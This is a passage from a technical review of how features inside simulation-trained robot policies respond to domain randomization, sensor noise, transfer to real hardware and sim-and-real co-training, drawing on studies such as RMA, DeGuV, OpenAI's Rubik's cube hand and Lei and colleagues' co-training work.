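| Jaco | No | 0.14 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Jaco | Yes | 0.11 → 0.65 | 0.43 → 1.21 | 0.66 → 1.37 |

Scores were higher with randomization and generally rose with depth, so later layers carried less of the difference in appearance. At the largest LSTM score, 1.37, about 25% of the nearby weight comes from the same condition, compared with about 52% for the same setting without randomization. The LSTM score changed least, from 0.68 to 0.73, in the Jaco setting that did badly on plain visuals.

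These scores describe a two-dimensional map of the activations, made with t-SNE, not the activations themselves. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide differences. Lei and colleagues found that a small probe could tell two domains apart with about 100% accuracy even where their representations seemed well aligned in low dimensions. So overlap on a map is consistent with invariance but doesn't establish it.

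Separation on the map also doesn't mean that a policy will fail. In the Jaco networks with joint-state input, noisy images were among the least mixed with normal ones, but the randomized policies still reached 89.6% of the targets under noise. A feature for the ball can keep working when the overall activations shift, as long as they shift mostly along other directions.

### Interpretations that failed a second test

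Dai and colleagues tested the same networks in several ways, and the results often disagreed. One method was the saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of an image affects the network's output. To make the maps, they covered one small region of the image at a time and measured how much the output changed. They first used a blur as the cover, but some policies apparently treated the blurred patch as the target. They then used the same region from an average image instead, to make the patch look more like ordinary background.

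Even the improved saliency maps didn't predict behaviour well. Among the randomized Fetch policies, the map showed saliency over the red cube for the policy with joint-state input and none for the policy without it. Yet adding the cube lowered average success by only about 3 points for the first policy and by 7 for the second. Among the Jaco policies without randomization, the map showed strong saliency over the cube in one setting and very little in the other, but success fell by more than 70 points in both when the cube appeared.

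Activation maximization was more clearly wrong about one first-layer filter in the randomized Jaco network with joint-state input. It generated an almost black image for the filter, which made it look "dead", or unused. But switching the filter off cut success from 81% to 72%, so the policy was using it.

Dai and colleagues reset the weights of the LSTM, the networks' memory, to their untrained values. This tests whether the layer's training mattered, and nearly all the networks still performed well. Holding the LSTM's state constant tests whether a policy uses the information it carries, and this made the randomized policies perform much worse. The two results are compatible because even an untrained recurrent layer can carry information from one step to the next.

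Dai and colleagues also expected randomization to make networks more redundant, so that removing any one filter would matter less, but their tests didn't support this. Removing a filter barely affected Fetch policies, whether or not they were trained with randomization, while some filters in Jaco policies mattered a lot. When a policy was already performing poorly in a test condition, removing a filter sometimes improved it. Randomization may make a policy robust to new images but not to internal changes, so a steering or removal test on a randomized policy needs its own baseline.

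### Penalizing changes in the features

Randomization encourages invariance only indirectly, because a network can earn a high reward on every background by learning something different for each. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed rewarding invariance directly. Their agent acts in one version of the environment. For each image $s$, training also uses a recoloured version $\phi(s)$ and minimizes

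$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, \| f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s)) \|_2^2 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual loss for learning the task, and $f_\theta$ is the activation of the last hidden layer. The second term grows when recolouring changes that activation, and $\lambda$ is that term's weight.

This has a useful consequence for probes. If a probe computes the score $w^\top f_\theta(s)$, recolouring can change the score by at most

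$$|w^\top f_\theta(s) - w^\top f_\theta(\phi(s))| \le \|w\| \, \|f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s))\| .$$

A small distance between the two activations therefore limits the change along every direction in that layer, including directions nobody has named. However, a network can reduce the penalty by making all its activations smaller. A probe would then need larger weights $w$, so the same distance could change its output more. Researchers should therefore compare the distance with how much activations normally vary between scenes.

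Slaoui and colleagues first tested the penalty on Cartpole, a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. The background colour varied over half of all possible colours. They measured the standard deviation of each network's estimate of future reward across these colours. Averaged over ten seeds, it was 10.1 for an agent trained only on white, 6.2 with ordinary randomization and 3.7 with the penalty. On a t-SNE map, activations for pink and green backgrounds were clearly separate in the agent trained with ordinary randomization but similar in the penalized agent.

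This is compatible with the finding by Dai and colleagues that randomization makes activations overlap. They compared randomized networks with ones trained on plain visuals, while Slaoui and colleagues used their maps to compare randomized networks with penalized ones. The three standard deviations fit both results, since randomization reduced the effect of colour without removing it. Slaoui and colleagues also trained differently, choosing a new colour once per episode instead of at every step. A randomized policy may thus have one "pole leaning left" feature that works on all backgrounds, or different versions for different colours. To find out which, researchers have to train the probe on some backgrounds and test it on others.

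On CarRacing, a simulated driving task in which part of the background could take any colour, ordinary randomization failed to produce a working agent, while the penalized agents learned to drive and coped with a wide range of backgrounds. But the penalty covers only the variations seen in training. When Slaoui and colleagues tested Cartpole agents on greys darker than any in training, neither the randomized nor the penalized agents performed well. A real camera image may differ from every simulated one in ways that recolouring doesn't cover, and the loss doesn't limit how far those differences move the features.

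The method is also better suited to changes in appearance than to changes in physics. Slaoui and colleagues point out that visual changes shouldn't affect what a policy does, whereas changes in physics should. An arm pushing a heavier box may have to push harder, so a penalty that erased all information about the box's weight could remove a feature the policy needs.

### Does varied training make features easier to understand?

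A direction may be invariant, responding the same way on every background, and still have no meaning that a person can recognize. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked whether more varied training also leads to features that people can understand. They studied CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and saws to reach a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so they could train networks on as few as 100 levels or as many as 100,000.

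They trained two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers independently judged the eight features that the method identified in each network. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the network's prediction of success made sense. The table averages the four ratings and the two networks' success rates.

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | New levels completed |
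|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

With 100 levels, the network seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, and its features often responded to irrelevant background objects. With many levels, it had to recognize coins, enemies and saws wherever they appeared. To explain this, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, according to which people can usually understand a network's features for objects if and only if the objects varied enough in training. The same would apply to simpler patterns, such as edges and colours, and to more abstract ones. The researchers don't expect variety to always be enough, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

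The ratings are noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

They did check some features by changing the network. After they edited its weights to remove the saw feature, collisions with saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. So the feature did help the network avoid saws, as its name implies. But collisions rose to 32.20% when they made saws invisible to the original network, so the network also had another way to detect them.

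CoinRun varied where objects appeared but used only a handful of visual patterns. As the hypothesis would predict, the understandable features were at the level of objects, while the features in earlier layers seemed mostly to be memorized combinations of colours. Dai and colleagues constantly varied colours and textures, but their scene always contained the same arm and a red ball. The hypothesis would predict clearer low-level features in this case, and across their 40 networks the first-layer filters did have more spatial structure with randomization. This average improvement doesn't mean that every important filter can be interpreted, as the apparently dead one illustrates.

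Another result from Hilton and colleagues counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. They retrained their network with automatically generated images for the game's objects and tried adding noise to the pixels, but activation maximization still produced featureless clouds of colour. They argued that the network could still solve the game with visual shortcuts, such as small groups of pixels, so the extra variety didn't force it to learn more. Similarly, randomizing the table's texture may do little for a robot policy's "bowl" feature if the bowl is still the only round object in the scene.

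### Comparing one network with another

Dai and colleagues trained each network separately and did not match individual features between networks. Their results show that randomized networks differ from the others on average, but not whether a "red" feature became a "ball" feature or a different feature took over its role. Matching filters by number wouldn't settle this, since training can place similar detectors in different positions.

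*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) illustrates the difficulty in CarRacing. Across about 800 matched frames with green and red grass, the original activations had low similarity even for the same moment on the track. Re-expressing them in relative coordinates, which describe each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples, made the activations for matching frames highly similar. A probe copied from one activation space to the other could therefore fail until the two are aligned. Even a successful match wouldn't show that any particular feature had the same effect on steering.

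Networks are easier to compare when they start from identical weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. For walking, dancing and a spinning kick, they trained one policy with domain randomization and one without, both from the same initial weights. These policies use joint readings and other body data but no camera, so the randomization varied physics and sensing rather than appearance.

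The first layers of the randomized and unrandomized networks in each pair looked very similar overall. The networks generally gave the largest weights to inputs from the waist and hips, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the structure of the robot's body. But the individual weights differed substantially within each pair. Cheng and colleagues also tried blending the two networks. The blends did not work across all three motions, though they might have if randomization had only moved the weights a little way along a straight path.

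This suggests that a broad interpretation, such as "the first layer gives most weight to the hips", may survive randomization more easily than an interpretation of one unit. The evidence is limited to pictures of first-layer weights, though, and nobody tracked what any unit responded to. The team ran policies on a real G1, but those were new networks whose weights came from a generative model, so the robot trials didn't test the comparison.

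The training objective can also matter. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) compares DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, with a new method designed to ignore distracting scenery. In a cube-lifting task, the activations closest to a given one came from scenes with a similar background in DreamerV3, while with the new method they came from different scenes with the gripper and cube in the same arrangement. A "cube in gripper" direction has a better chance of holding across backgrounds with the new method, but this comparison alone can't show that such a direction exists or that the policy uses it.

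Other recent work measures behaviour under randomization in far more realistic settings but doesn't report on features. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid's success rate at opening doors with unfamiliar appearances fell to 5–20% when training used no visual randomization. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested VLAs on real robots with no real-world training data for the tasks. Varying the table height and camera position helped most, and varying the appearance helped further. This is consistent with Dai and colleagues' study, in which policies failed when the camera moved. But we can't tell from success on the robot whether a VLA has learned one "bowl" feature that works from every viewpoint or separate features for different camera positions.

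## Do features stay reliable on hardware when the weights do not change?

When engineers copy a policy to a robot without further training, the policy's features keep their directions but can still become much less reliable. Real sensors are noisier than simulated ones, so a feature may fire when the property it is named for is absent. The robot's own mistakes can also lead it into situations that never occurred in the simulator. Researchers have read internal estimates from several simulation-trained robots as they walked or drove. The estimates mostly looked sensible, but researchers have rarely compared them with physical measurements.

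### What moves the activations

Suppose a "bowl grasped" feature has direction $w$, so its score on an input $z$ is $w^\top h(z)$. If a real sensor adds a small error $\varepsilon$ to the input, the score changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx w^\top J\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $J$ holds the rate at which each activation changes with each input. Random errors with covariance $\Sigma$ add a variance of $w^\top J \Sigma J^\top w$ to the score. This amount depends on the direction $w$, so the same camera noise can ruin one feature and barely affect another. A policy's success rate under noise, which Dai and colleagues measured, therefore doesn't tell us how much noise reaches any one feature.

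Other errors stay the same from frame to frame. A joint sensor that always reads two degrees too high tends to shift the score in one direction instead of spreading it out. Delay can make the inputs disagree. If the joint readings are current but the camera image is 100 milliseconds old, the hand in the image lags behind the position given by the joint readings. In a simulator with perfect timing the two always agree, so the training data for a probe fitted there includes no activations from such a mismatch.

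Robots sometimes run networks at reduced numerical precision to save time and power. This rounds the weights as well as the activations, so the network on the robot differs slightly from the original. If the robot's computer rounds each activation to the nearest 1/16, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.018 in each coordinate. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is the same along any direction of length one. This error is small, but errors from earlier layers can add up. Researchers can measure the total effect without a robot or labels by running the network on the same recorded images at both precisions and comparing the scores.

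An unfamiliar object, such as a person's hand, can also activate the wrong SAE features. The encoder applies the same weights to every input, so an SAE trained on simulated tabletop scenes might represent the hand as a mixture of gripper and bowl features.

The robot itself also changes over time. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver, and that joints wear and change with temperature. Simulators rarely include any of this. A feature that passed its checks on a new robot with a full battery may need checking again later.

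### How noise affects precision

To illustrate how much damage noise can do, suppose the grasp feature fires when its score exceeds 1.0. In the simulator, its scores on frames without a grasp follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The threshold is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the feature fires falsely on about 0.04% of these frames.

Now suppose the real sensors add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.52. Variances add, so the standard deviation doubles to $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.52^2} = 0.6$. The threshold is then only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the feature fires falsely on about 4.8% of the frames without a grasp, more than a hundred times as often as before.

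If 1,000 of 10,000 frames show a grasp and the hit rate is 0.8, the feature fires correctly on 800 frames. It also fires on about 4 of the 9,000 frames without a grasp in the simulator, and on about 430 on the robot. Its precision falls from above 0.99 to 0.65. Recomputing precision for a different share of grasps can't correct this, because the false-firing rate has changed.

The noise would probably affect the grasp frames too. If their scores in the simulator had a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the simulator hit rate would be 0.8, as before. The table shows how this feature changes under several conditions.

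| Condition | False-firing rate | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.04% | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| Robot, noise on all frames | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Same noise, threshold raised to 2.0 | 0.04% | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| No added noise, but every score 0.5 too high | 4.8% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Raising the threshold restores most of the precision, but the feature then misses almost nine in ten grasps. The feature would still meet Ahmed and colleagues' limits for both precision and recall.

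The bottom row has the same false-firing rate as the noisy robot but needs a different fix. If the errors are independent between frames, averaging the score over four frames halves the spread, back to 0.3. Averaging does not remove a constant offset, which the researcher would have to estimate and subtract. Averaging also blurs short events. On a robot that takes 20 steps a second, four frames last 0.2 seconds, and a bowl can start to slip in less time.

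### Situations that the simulated run never reached

A policy's actions determine its next inputs, so small errors can compound. Suppose the real gripper closes a few millimetres off centre and tilts the bowl. The next image shows a tilted bowl, which may cause a worse action, and the activations move further from those in the original recordings. Lu and colleagues trained their OpenVLA probes only on successful episodes. The probes might also work on a tilted bowl, but testing them on other successful episodes can't show whether they do.

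Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *RMA*, where they trained a network to estimate physical conditions from a walking robot's movements. A simulated robot that was given its exact conditions would always have walked well, so the network would have had no examples of stumbling. They therefore had the robot walk using the network's own poor estimates, trained the network to predict the simulator's true values from the resulting movements, and repeated the process.

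A researcher can collect data for a probe in the same way. They run the policy in simulation with added noise and delay until it makes mistakes, and the simulator still labels every frame. This can reveal a probe that works only when the policy performs well, but it doesn't replace a test on the robot, since the simulated mistakes may differ from the real ones.

### Estimates of the ground on walking robots

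Kumar and colleagues built rapid motor adaptation (RMA) for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg and walked without a camera in this study. In simulation, a list $e_t$ of 17 numbers gave the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the terrain height. An encoder compressed this list into a vector of eight numbers, $z_t = \mu(e_t)$, which the walking policy received along with its joint readings.

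Nobody can supply $e_t$ on a real robot. A separate adaptation module therefore estimates the vector from the last 50 states $x$ and actions $a$, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{with training loss } \|\hat z_t - z_t\|_2^2 .$$

This can work because the legs don't move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the conditions. For example, a foot slides further on ice than on concrete. Kumar and colleagues trained both the policy and the module in simulation and copied them to the robot unchanged.

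Kumar and colleagues then poured oil on a plastic sheet and covered the robot's feet with plastic. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. For one crossing, they plotted two of the vector's eight components over time. Both changed when the robot began to slip, about two seconds into the plot, and stayed changed after the gait had roughly recovered its rhythm. They concluded that the module had detected the slip and that the vector continued to capture the slippery surface.

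The two components stayed changed after the robot recovered, which suggests they don't only follow the disturbance to the gait. But the knee torque also stayed slightly higher, and the module receives joint movements and commands, so the components may track how hard the legs are working on any surface. The vector also shifted when the robot carried a 5 kg load. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the estimate with measured friction in either case, so the interpretation is plausible but unconfirmed.

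They write that the vector need not be "correct in some 'ground truth' sense" as long as it leads to the right action. Different conditions can have the same effect on the legs. For instance, a heavy load and weak motors both make a joint lag behind its command, and the policy may not need to distinguish them. So a component that a researcher names "friction" could represent a mixture of conditions, even in the simulator.

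Simulated tests by Kumar and colleagues suggest that a more readable estimate can make a worse controller. The robot succeeded in 56.5% of episodes when a module estimated the 17 physical numbers directly, compared with 73.5% when it estimated the eight-number vector and 52.1% with no adaptation module. The adaptation module also helped the physical robot, which carried loads of up to 12 kg with it but failed to move forward with more than 8 kg without it. These results show that the policy uses the vector as a whole, but they don't identify what any component represents.

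On some surfaces, there may be no correct value to compare the estimate with. The robot walked across a memory-foam mattress, but none of the 17 numbers describes softness. The module can only produce a vector similar to those it learned from firm simulated ground. For a 5 kg load, in contrast, researchers could put the known weight into the encoder $\mu$, measure or estimate the other conditions, and check whether $\hat z_t$ is close to the encoder's output. Training covered loads of up to 6 kg, so at 12 kg the encoder's output would itself be an extrapolation.

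*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extends the method with a training phase in which the walking policy learns to work with the module's imperfect estimates. The resulting controller, trained entirely in simulation, enabled Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, to walk on foam and slippery surfaces. Because the policy had learned to tolerate errors in the vector, its success on a slippery floor is even weaker evidence that the vector represented the floor correctly.

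An estimate of terrain height is easier to check. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot a map of the heights around it as well as its joint and body readings. A recurrent encoder combines the two sources into a "belief state", which the policy uses to choose the robot's steps. Snow and glass can produce misleading maps, and soft plants can look like solid ground. When the map is unreliable, the policy can fall back on the joint and body readings.

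A decoder turns the belief state back into terrain heights that a person can inspect. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), a review, describes the robot walking onto a block of foam. The decoded terrain was at first at the height of the foam. After a leg sank through, the decoded terrain dropped to the solid ground below and stayed there.

The foam block is better evidence than the oily sheet, because the researchers knew there was solid ground beneath the foam. If the decoder had only copied the height map, it would have kept showing the top of the block. But a leg's joint angles show how far its foot has sunk, so a simple calculation could correct the height directly under the foot. The example is also a picture of one block rather than an average error over many steps, so it doesn't show how often the belief is wrong in snow or long grass.

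### Masks that look alike

Some policies have a part that people can inspect without a probe. Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, trained a robot arm in simulation with a network that hides most of each camera image from the policy. It takes a depth image $s^D$, which records the distance to each point, and produces a mask with values between 0 and 1. The policy receives

$$s^{\mathrm{masked}} = s^{\mathrm{RGB}} \odot M_\theta(s^{D}),$$

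so each pixel of the colour image is multiplied by the corresponding value in the mask. The mask network learns from the same reward signal as the policy, without labels for the relevant objects.

In a simulated cube-lifting task, the mask left 16.08% of the image visible, whether the colours, textures and lighting differed slightly or a lot from training. Pham and colleagues then ran the policy without further training on a Franka Emika arm, a common research robot. The masked images from the real camera looked similar to the simulated ones, with the gripper, the hand and the cube still visible.

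If a mask sets a pixel to zero, that pixel's original colour can't affect the policy's action at that step, in simulation or on the robot. This follows from how the network is built, so it holds for any input. It is much harder to establish how the policy uses the remaining pixels. A visible cube may have no influence on the action, and the outline of the mask itself carries information about the scene.

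The mask is also stable in simulation partly because the network receives depth images. Changes in colour and brightness don't affect depth, so the same arrangement of objects should produce the same mask. A real depth camera makes errors that the simulated one doesn't, which makes the Franka trial a harder test. However, Pham and colleagues smoothed the depth images and filled the holes in them before the network received them. They compared the masks by eye, with no similarity score, and gave no success rate for the real arm.

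Their simulated results show that a similar mask doesn't guarantee similar performance. In the cube-lifting task, the average reward per episode was 443.85 in the training scenes, 293.80 with slight visual changes and 227.32 with large ones. The results varied widely between runs, but the policy lost about half its reward in the hardest scenes even though the mask still revealed the same share of the image. Some part of the policy that comes after the mask was evidently still sensitive to appearance.

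### Physical properties in a robot hand's memory

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a policy in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a human-like robot hand. The simulator varied the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and many other properties, but never gave the policy their values. The researchers asked whether the policy, which had an LSTM memory, had learned to work out these properties from how the cube moved.

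The researchers trained small nonlinear probes on the policy's memory to predict whether a property was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, accuracy was close to chance. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. The researchers suggest that mass matters less to this policy because it turns the cube slowly and carefully. A related policy, which tossed a plain block around to flip it, stored more information about mass.

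Another probe divided the possible cube sizes into eight equal ranges and gave a probability for each. Guessing among eight ranges means an uncertainty of three bits. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds, then levelled off at around two bits, which is equivalent to guessing among four ranges. The memory therefore contained only a rough estimate of size.

All these measurements come from simulated episodes. The researchers ran the policies on a real hand with the same weights but did not take probe readings there. For the block-turning policies, they provide an indirect link to the real hand. The policies in the table differ in how widely the simulator varied its properties during training, and the right-hand column gives the average number of successful turns in ten trials on the physical hand.

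| Range of variation in training | Accuracy of cube-size probe (simulation) | Successful turns (real hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 3.2 |
| Large | 0.79 | 13.3 |
| Extra large | 0.83 | 16.0 |

Policies with more information about block size in simulation did better on the robot. Perhaps a policy that can estimate its block's size adapts better to the real block. But the policies trained with more variation also trained for longer, from 0.64 days for the smallest range to 13.76 days for the large one, so many other abilities may have improved too.

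The size and mass probes would be fairly easy to test on the real hand, because a ruler and a scale can provide the labels. The test would need cubes of different sizes and masses, since a probe that always outputs "smaller than average" would be right every time on a single small cube. Gravity is harder to test because its average in the simulator was 9.80 m/s², which is also its value on Earth, so neither "above average" nor "below average" would be correct. If the gravity probe still gave one of these outputs consistently on the robot, some other difference from the simulator, such as stiffer fingers, might be affecting the policy's memory the way a change in gravity does.

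OpenAI also published a visualization of a two-minute simulated episode that divided the memory's activity into six groups. Each group was associated with a recognizable behaviour, and viewers could tell from the dominant group whether the hand was about to spin the cube or rotate its top face. In the paper's version of the analysis, Akkaya and colleagues used six factors but described four distinct groups. These behaviour labels are also untested on the physical hand.

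A separate vision network estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images, and the researchers did measure its errors on both simulated and real images. The table shows three of the seven versions.

| Version of the vision network | Orientation error: simulated → real | Position error: simulated → real |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with randomized images | 6.52° → 7.81° | 2.63 → 6.47 mm |
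| No randomization | 3.95° → 128.83° | 2.97 → 69.40 mm |
| Widest automatic randomization | 15.76° → 7.48° | 3.58 → 6.24 mm |

The version without randomization had the smallest orientation error of all seven in simulation and by far the largest on real images. With the widest automatic randomization, orientation was more accurate on real images than on simulated ones, possibly because the real scene was easier than many of the randomized ones. This network was trained to produce these estimates, so the result is not direct evidence about features researchers find inside a policy. But it shows that an estimate can fail badly on real images even when the network's weights don't change.

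### A map in a navigating robot's memory

Researchers working on indoor navigation have taken a probe from simulation to a physical robot. Earlier, *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (Sadek, Bono and colleagues, 2021) tested simulation-trained agents in two physical environments, examining both their performance and their ability to reason about what they saw. At the time, most tests of such agents on real robots measured only performance, in simplified laboratory conditions.

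In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained a probe in simulation to read an occupancy map from a navigation policy's memory. An occupancy map shows which places around the robot are free and which are blocked. The simulator provided the true map for training. They then applied the probe to the memory of a physical robot during 14 episodes and compared the result with a map of the building.

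This test held more constant between simulation and hardware than the others did. The policy and probe weights did not change, the property had the same name, and the reference came from outside the network.

The building map is an imperfect reference because the comparison doesn't account for furniture that people have moved or errors in the robot's estimated position. If the memory correctly contains a chair that is missing from the map, the chair counts as a mistake. An error in position can cause a larger mismatch. For example, on a map with squares 10 cm wide and walls one square thick, if the robot's estimated position is off by 30 cm, a perfectly remembered wall appears three squares away from the wall on the map, and the two don't overlap.

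Both problems usually lower the measured agreement for a good probe, so the result is likely to be an underestimate. However, a poor probe could also score well, because indoor spaces resemble each other and the area where a robot has just driven is always free. It could match much of the map by marking the robot's path as free and everything else as blocked. Comparing each decoded map with a map of the wrong part of the building would show how much of the agreement comes from such regularities.

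Janny and colleagues also tested the physical robot with delayed inputs and with its memory erased. If erasing the memory changes how the robot drives, the policy was using something in it. But erasure removes everything, including any record of the robot's speed or of where it has already looked, so a change in driving can't show that the policy was using the map in particular. Testing that would require changing only the remembered position of a wall and checking whether the robot steers around the new position.

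Janny and colleagues did other parts of the study in simulation. They trained a probe to predict the robot's future position from its memory and measured the probe's errors. Accurate predictions would be a sign of planning. They also tested the effect of noise in the odometry, the robot's running estimate of its own movement. The evidence from the physical robot therefore supports the claim that its memory contains a map more directly than the claim that its memory contains a plan.

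## Do policies trained on simulated and real data together use the same features for both?

Policies trained on simulated and real data together tend to represent similar scenes in similar ways, but one can still tell from their activations which domain an image came from. A feature could therefore be active during both a simulated grasp and a real one but lead to different movements. The main evidence comes from Lei and colleagues, who studied co-trained policies in pairs of simulators and on a real arm. They measured how closely the two domains' activations matched overall but did not identify individual features.

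### How co-training mixes two domains

The study uses diffusion policies. In training, the engineer adds random noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and an encoding of the camera images and joint readings. When the policy runs, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Co-training minimizes a weighted sum of the prediction errors on two datasets:

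$$\mathcal{L}_\rho = \rho\,\mathcal{L}_T + (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_S .$$

$T$ is the target domain, where the policy must work, and $S$ is the source domain, here a simulator. The mixing ratio $\rho$ sets how much the target data counts in training. With 50 target demonstrations and 3,000 simulated ones, pooling the data without reweighting gives $\rho = 50/3050$, or about 0.016. At $\rho = 0.1$, each target demonstration counts about 6.7 times as much as a simulated one.

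Lei and colleagues derived the best possible denoiser for this loss. At each step it combines the correction that the target data alone would give with the one that the simulated data alone would give. The weight on the target correction is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\rho\,p_T(a,h)}{\rho\,p_T(a,h) + (1-\rho)\,p_S(a,h)} ,$$

where $a$ is the partly denoised action and $h$ is the encoding of the current observation. The quantity $p_T$ is large when the target dataset contains similar encodings paired with actions close to $a$, and $p_S$ is the same for the simulated dataset. The values of $p_S/p_T$ in this table are invented, with $\rho = 0.1$.

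| Simulated and target encodings | $p_S/p_T$ | Weight on target data |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 0 | 1.00 |
| Close but distinguishable | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Overlapping, at the start of denoising | 1 | 0.10 |

If the encodings are disjoint, no simulated example lies near a real observation, so the policy relies entirely on its few target demonstrations and can't use simulated ones to fill the gaps between them. If the encodings are close but distinguishable, which Lei and colleagues call structured alignment, nearby simulated examples contribute while the target data still dominates.

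Overlapping encodings cause a different problem. Suppose the real mug is wider than the simulated one, so the gripper should stop at 8 cm on the robot and at 6 cm in the simulator. If both mugs have the same encoding, the policy cannot distinguish them. The initial random noise then determines which of the two actions denoising produces, so the policy sometimes commands the real gripper to close to 6 cm.

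### Separating alignment from the mixing ratio

The formula describes a perfect fit to the training data, which a real network won't achieve. Lei and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a small network that maps three numbers to two. They trained it on about 30 target samples and 3,000 source samples. Two of the inputs were aligned across the domains, and the third set the distance between the domains.

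When the two domains were far apart, the network mostly memorized its target samples and couldn't predict the rest of the target pattern. When they overlapped, its outputs scattered between the two domains' answers. At an intermediate distance, it reproduced the target pattern well, and with suitable settings it made reasonable predictions even where it had no target samples.

The distance between the domains explained around 50% of the variance in the network's error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20%. These shares depend on which distances and ratios the researchers tried, so they may not hold for another system. Changing the ratio made almost no difference when the distance was very small or very large.

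### Alignment and success in robot policies

Researchers can't set the distance between encodings by hand in a robot policy, because the encoder is trained with the rest of the policy. Lei and colleagues instead varied the mixing ratio and measured the resulting alignment. Their three tasks were assembling a nut, hanging up a mug, and a longer task of clearing a mug away. Each had 50 human demonstrations in the target domain and about 3,000 simulated ones, which software had generated from another 50 human demonstrations. The eight mixing ratios were 0, 0.005, 0.016, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

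The target domain was a real robot in some experiments and, in others, a second simulator that differed from the first in appearance, physics or both. When both domains were simulated, success always peaked at ratios between 0.016 and 0.3, and co-training did better than training on data from the first simulator and then fine-tuning on target data.

The researchers measured alignment by calculating the Wasserstein distance between 1,024 encodings from each domain. This is the smallest average distance that one domain's encodings must move to match the other's. Smaller distances went with higher success. The correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, although in some settings one of the two correlation measures was only about 0.4. The exception was the pair of simulators that differed only in physics, where the correlation was sometimes negative.

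This correlation doesn't show that alignment caused the success, because the mixing ratio changes both. So Lei and colleagues kept the ratio at 0.1 and added a training term that pushed the two domains' encodings apart.

| Task | Co-training | With encodings pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| NutAssembly | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| MugCleanup | 0.44 | 0.415 |
| MugHang | 0.27 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.47 |

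Success fell on all three tasks, which supports a causal role for alignment, but the effect is small. If each figure comes from 200 trials, as elsewhere in the study, chance could explain the drop on any one task. The extra term may also have hurt the policy in some way unrelated to alignment.

### Why the policy needs to know its domain

Even when the encodings looked well aligned, a small classifier could distinguish the domains almost perfectly in every setting. Lei and colleagues argue that the policy needs this information to adapt its actions. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse when the simulators differed only in physics than when they also differed in appearance. Objects with different masses and friction looked much the same, so the policy had few visual cues about which actions would work.

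Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, had already tested this more directly. Their robot pushed a T-shaped block to a marked position. When two simulators had different physics, making them look identical lowered the success rate, and adding an input that identified the simulator restored it. When the physics matched, making them look identical raised the success rate.

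They also trained probes to tell from the activations of policies trained on both kinds of data whether an input was real or simulated. The probes were 100% accurate on the encoded observation and 74% to 93% accurate on the final activation. The last layer therefore still carried this information, although a probe can't show that the policy used it. The experiment with the extra input is better evidence of use, because it changed the information the policy received and measured the effect on its success.

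The near-perfect classifier in the study by Lei and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their explanation. If it worked in every setting, including where only the physics differed, the encodings there must also have contained information about the domain. The classifier may have picked up faint traces, such as a slight difference in object size, that the policy didn't use.

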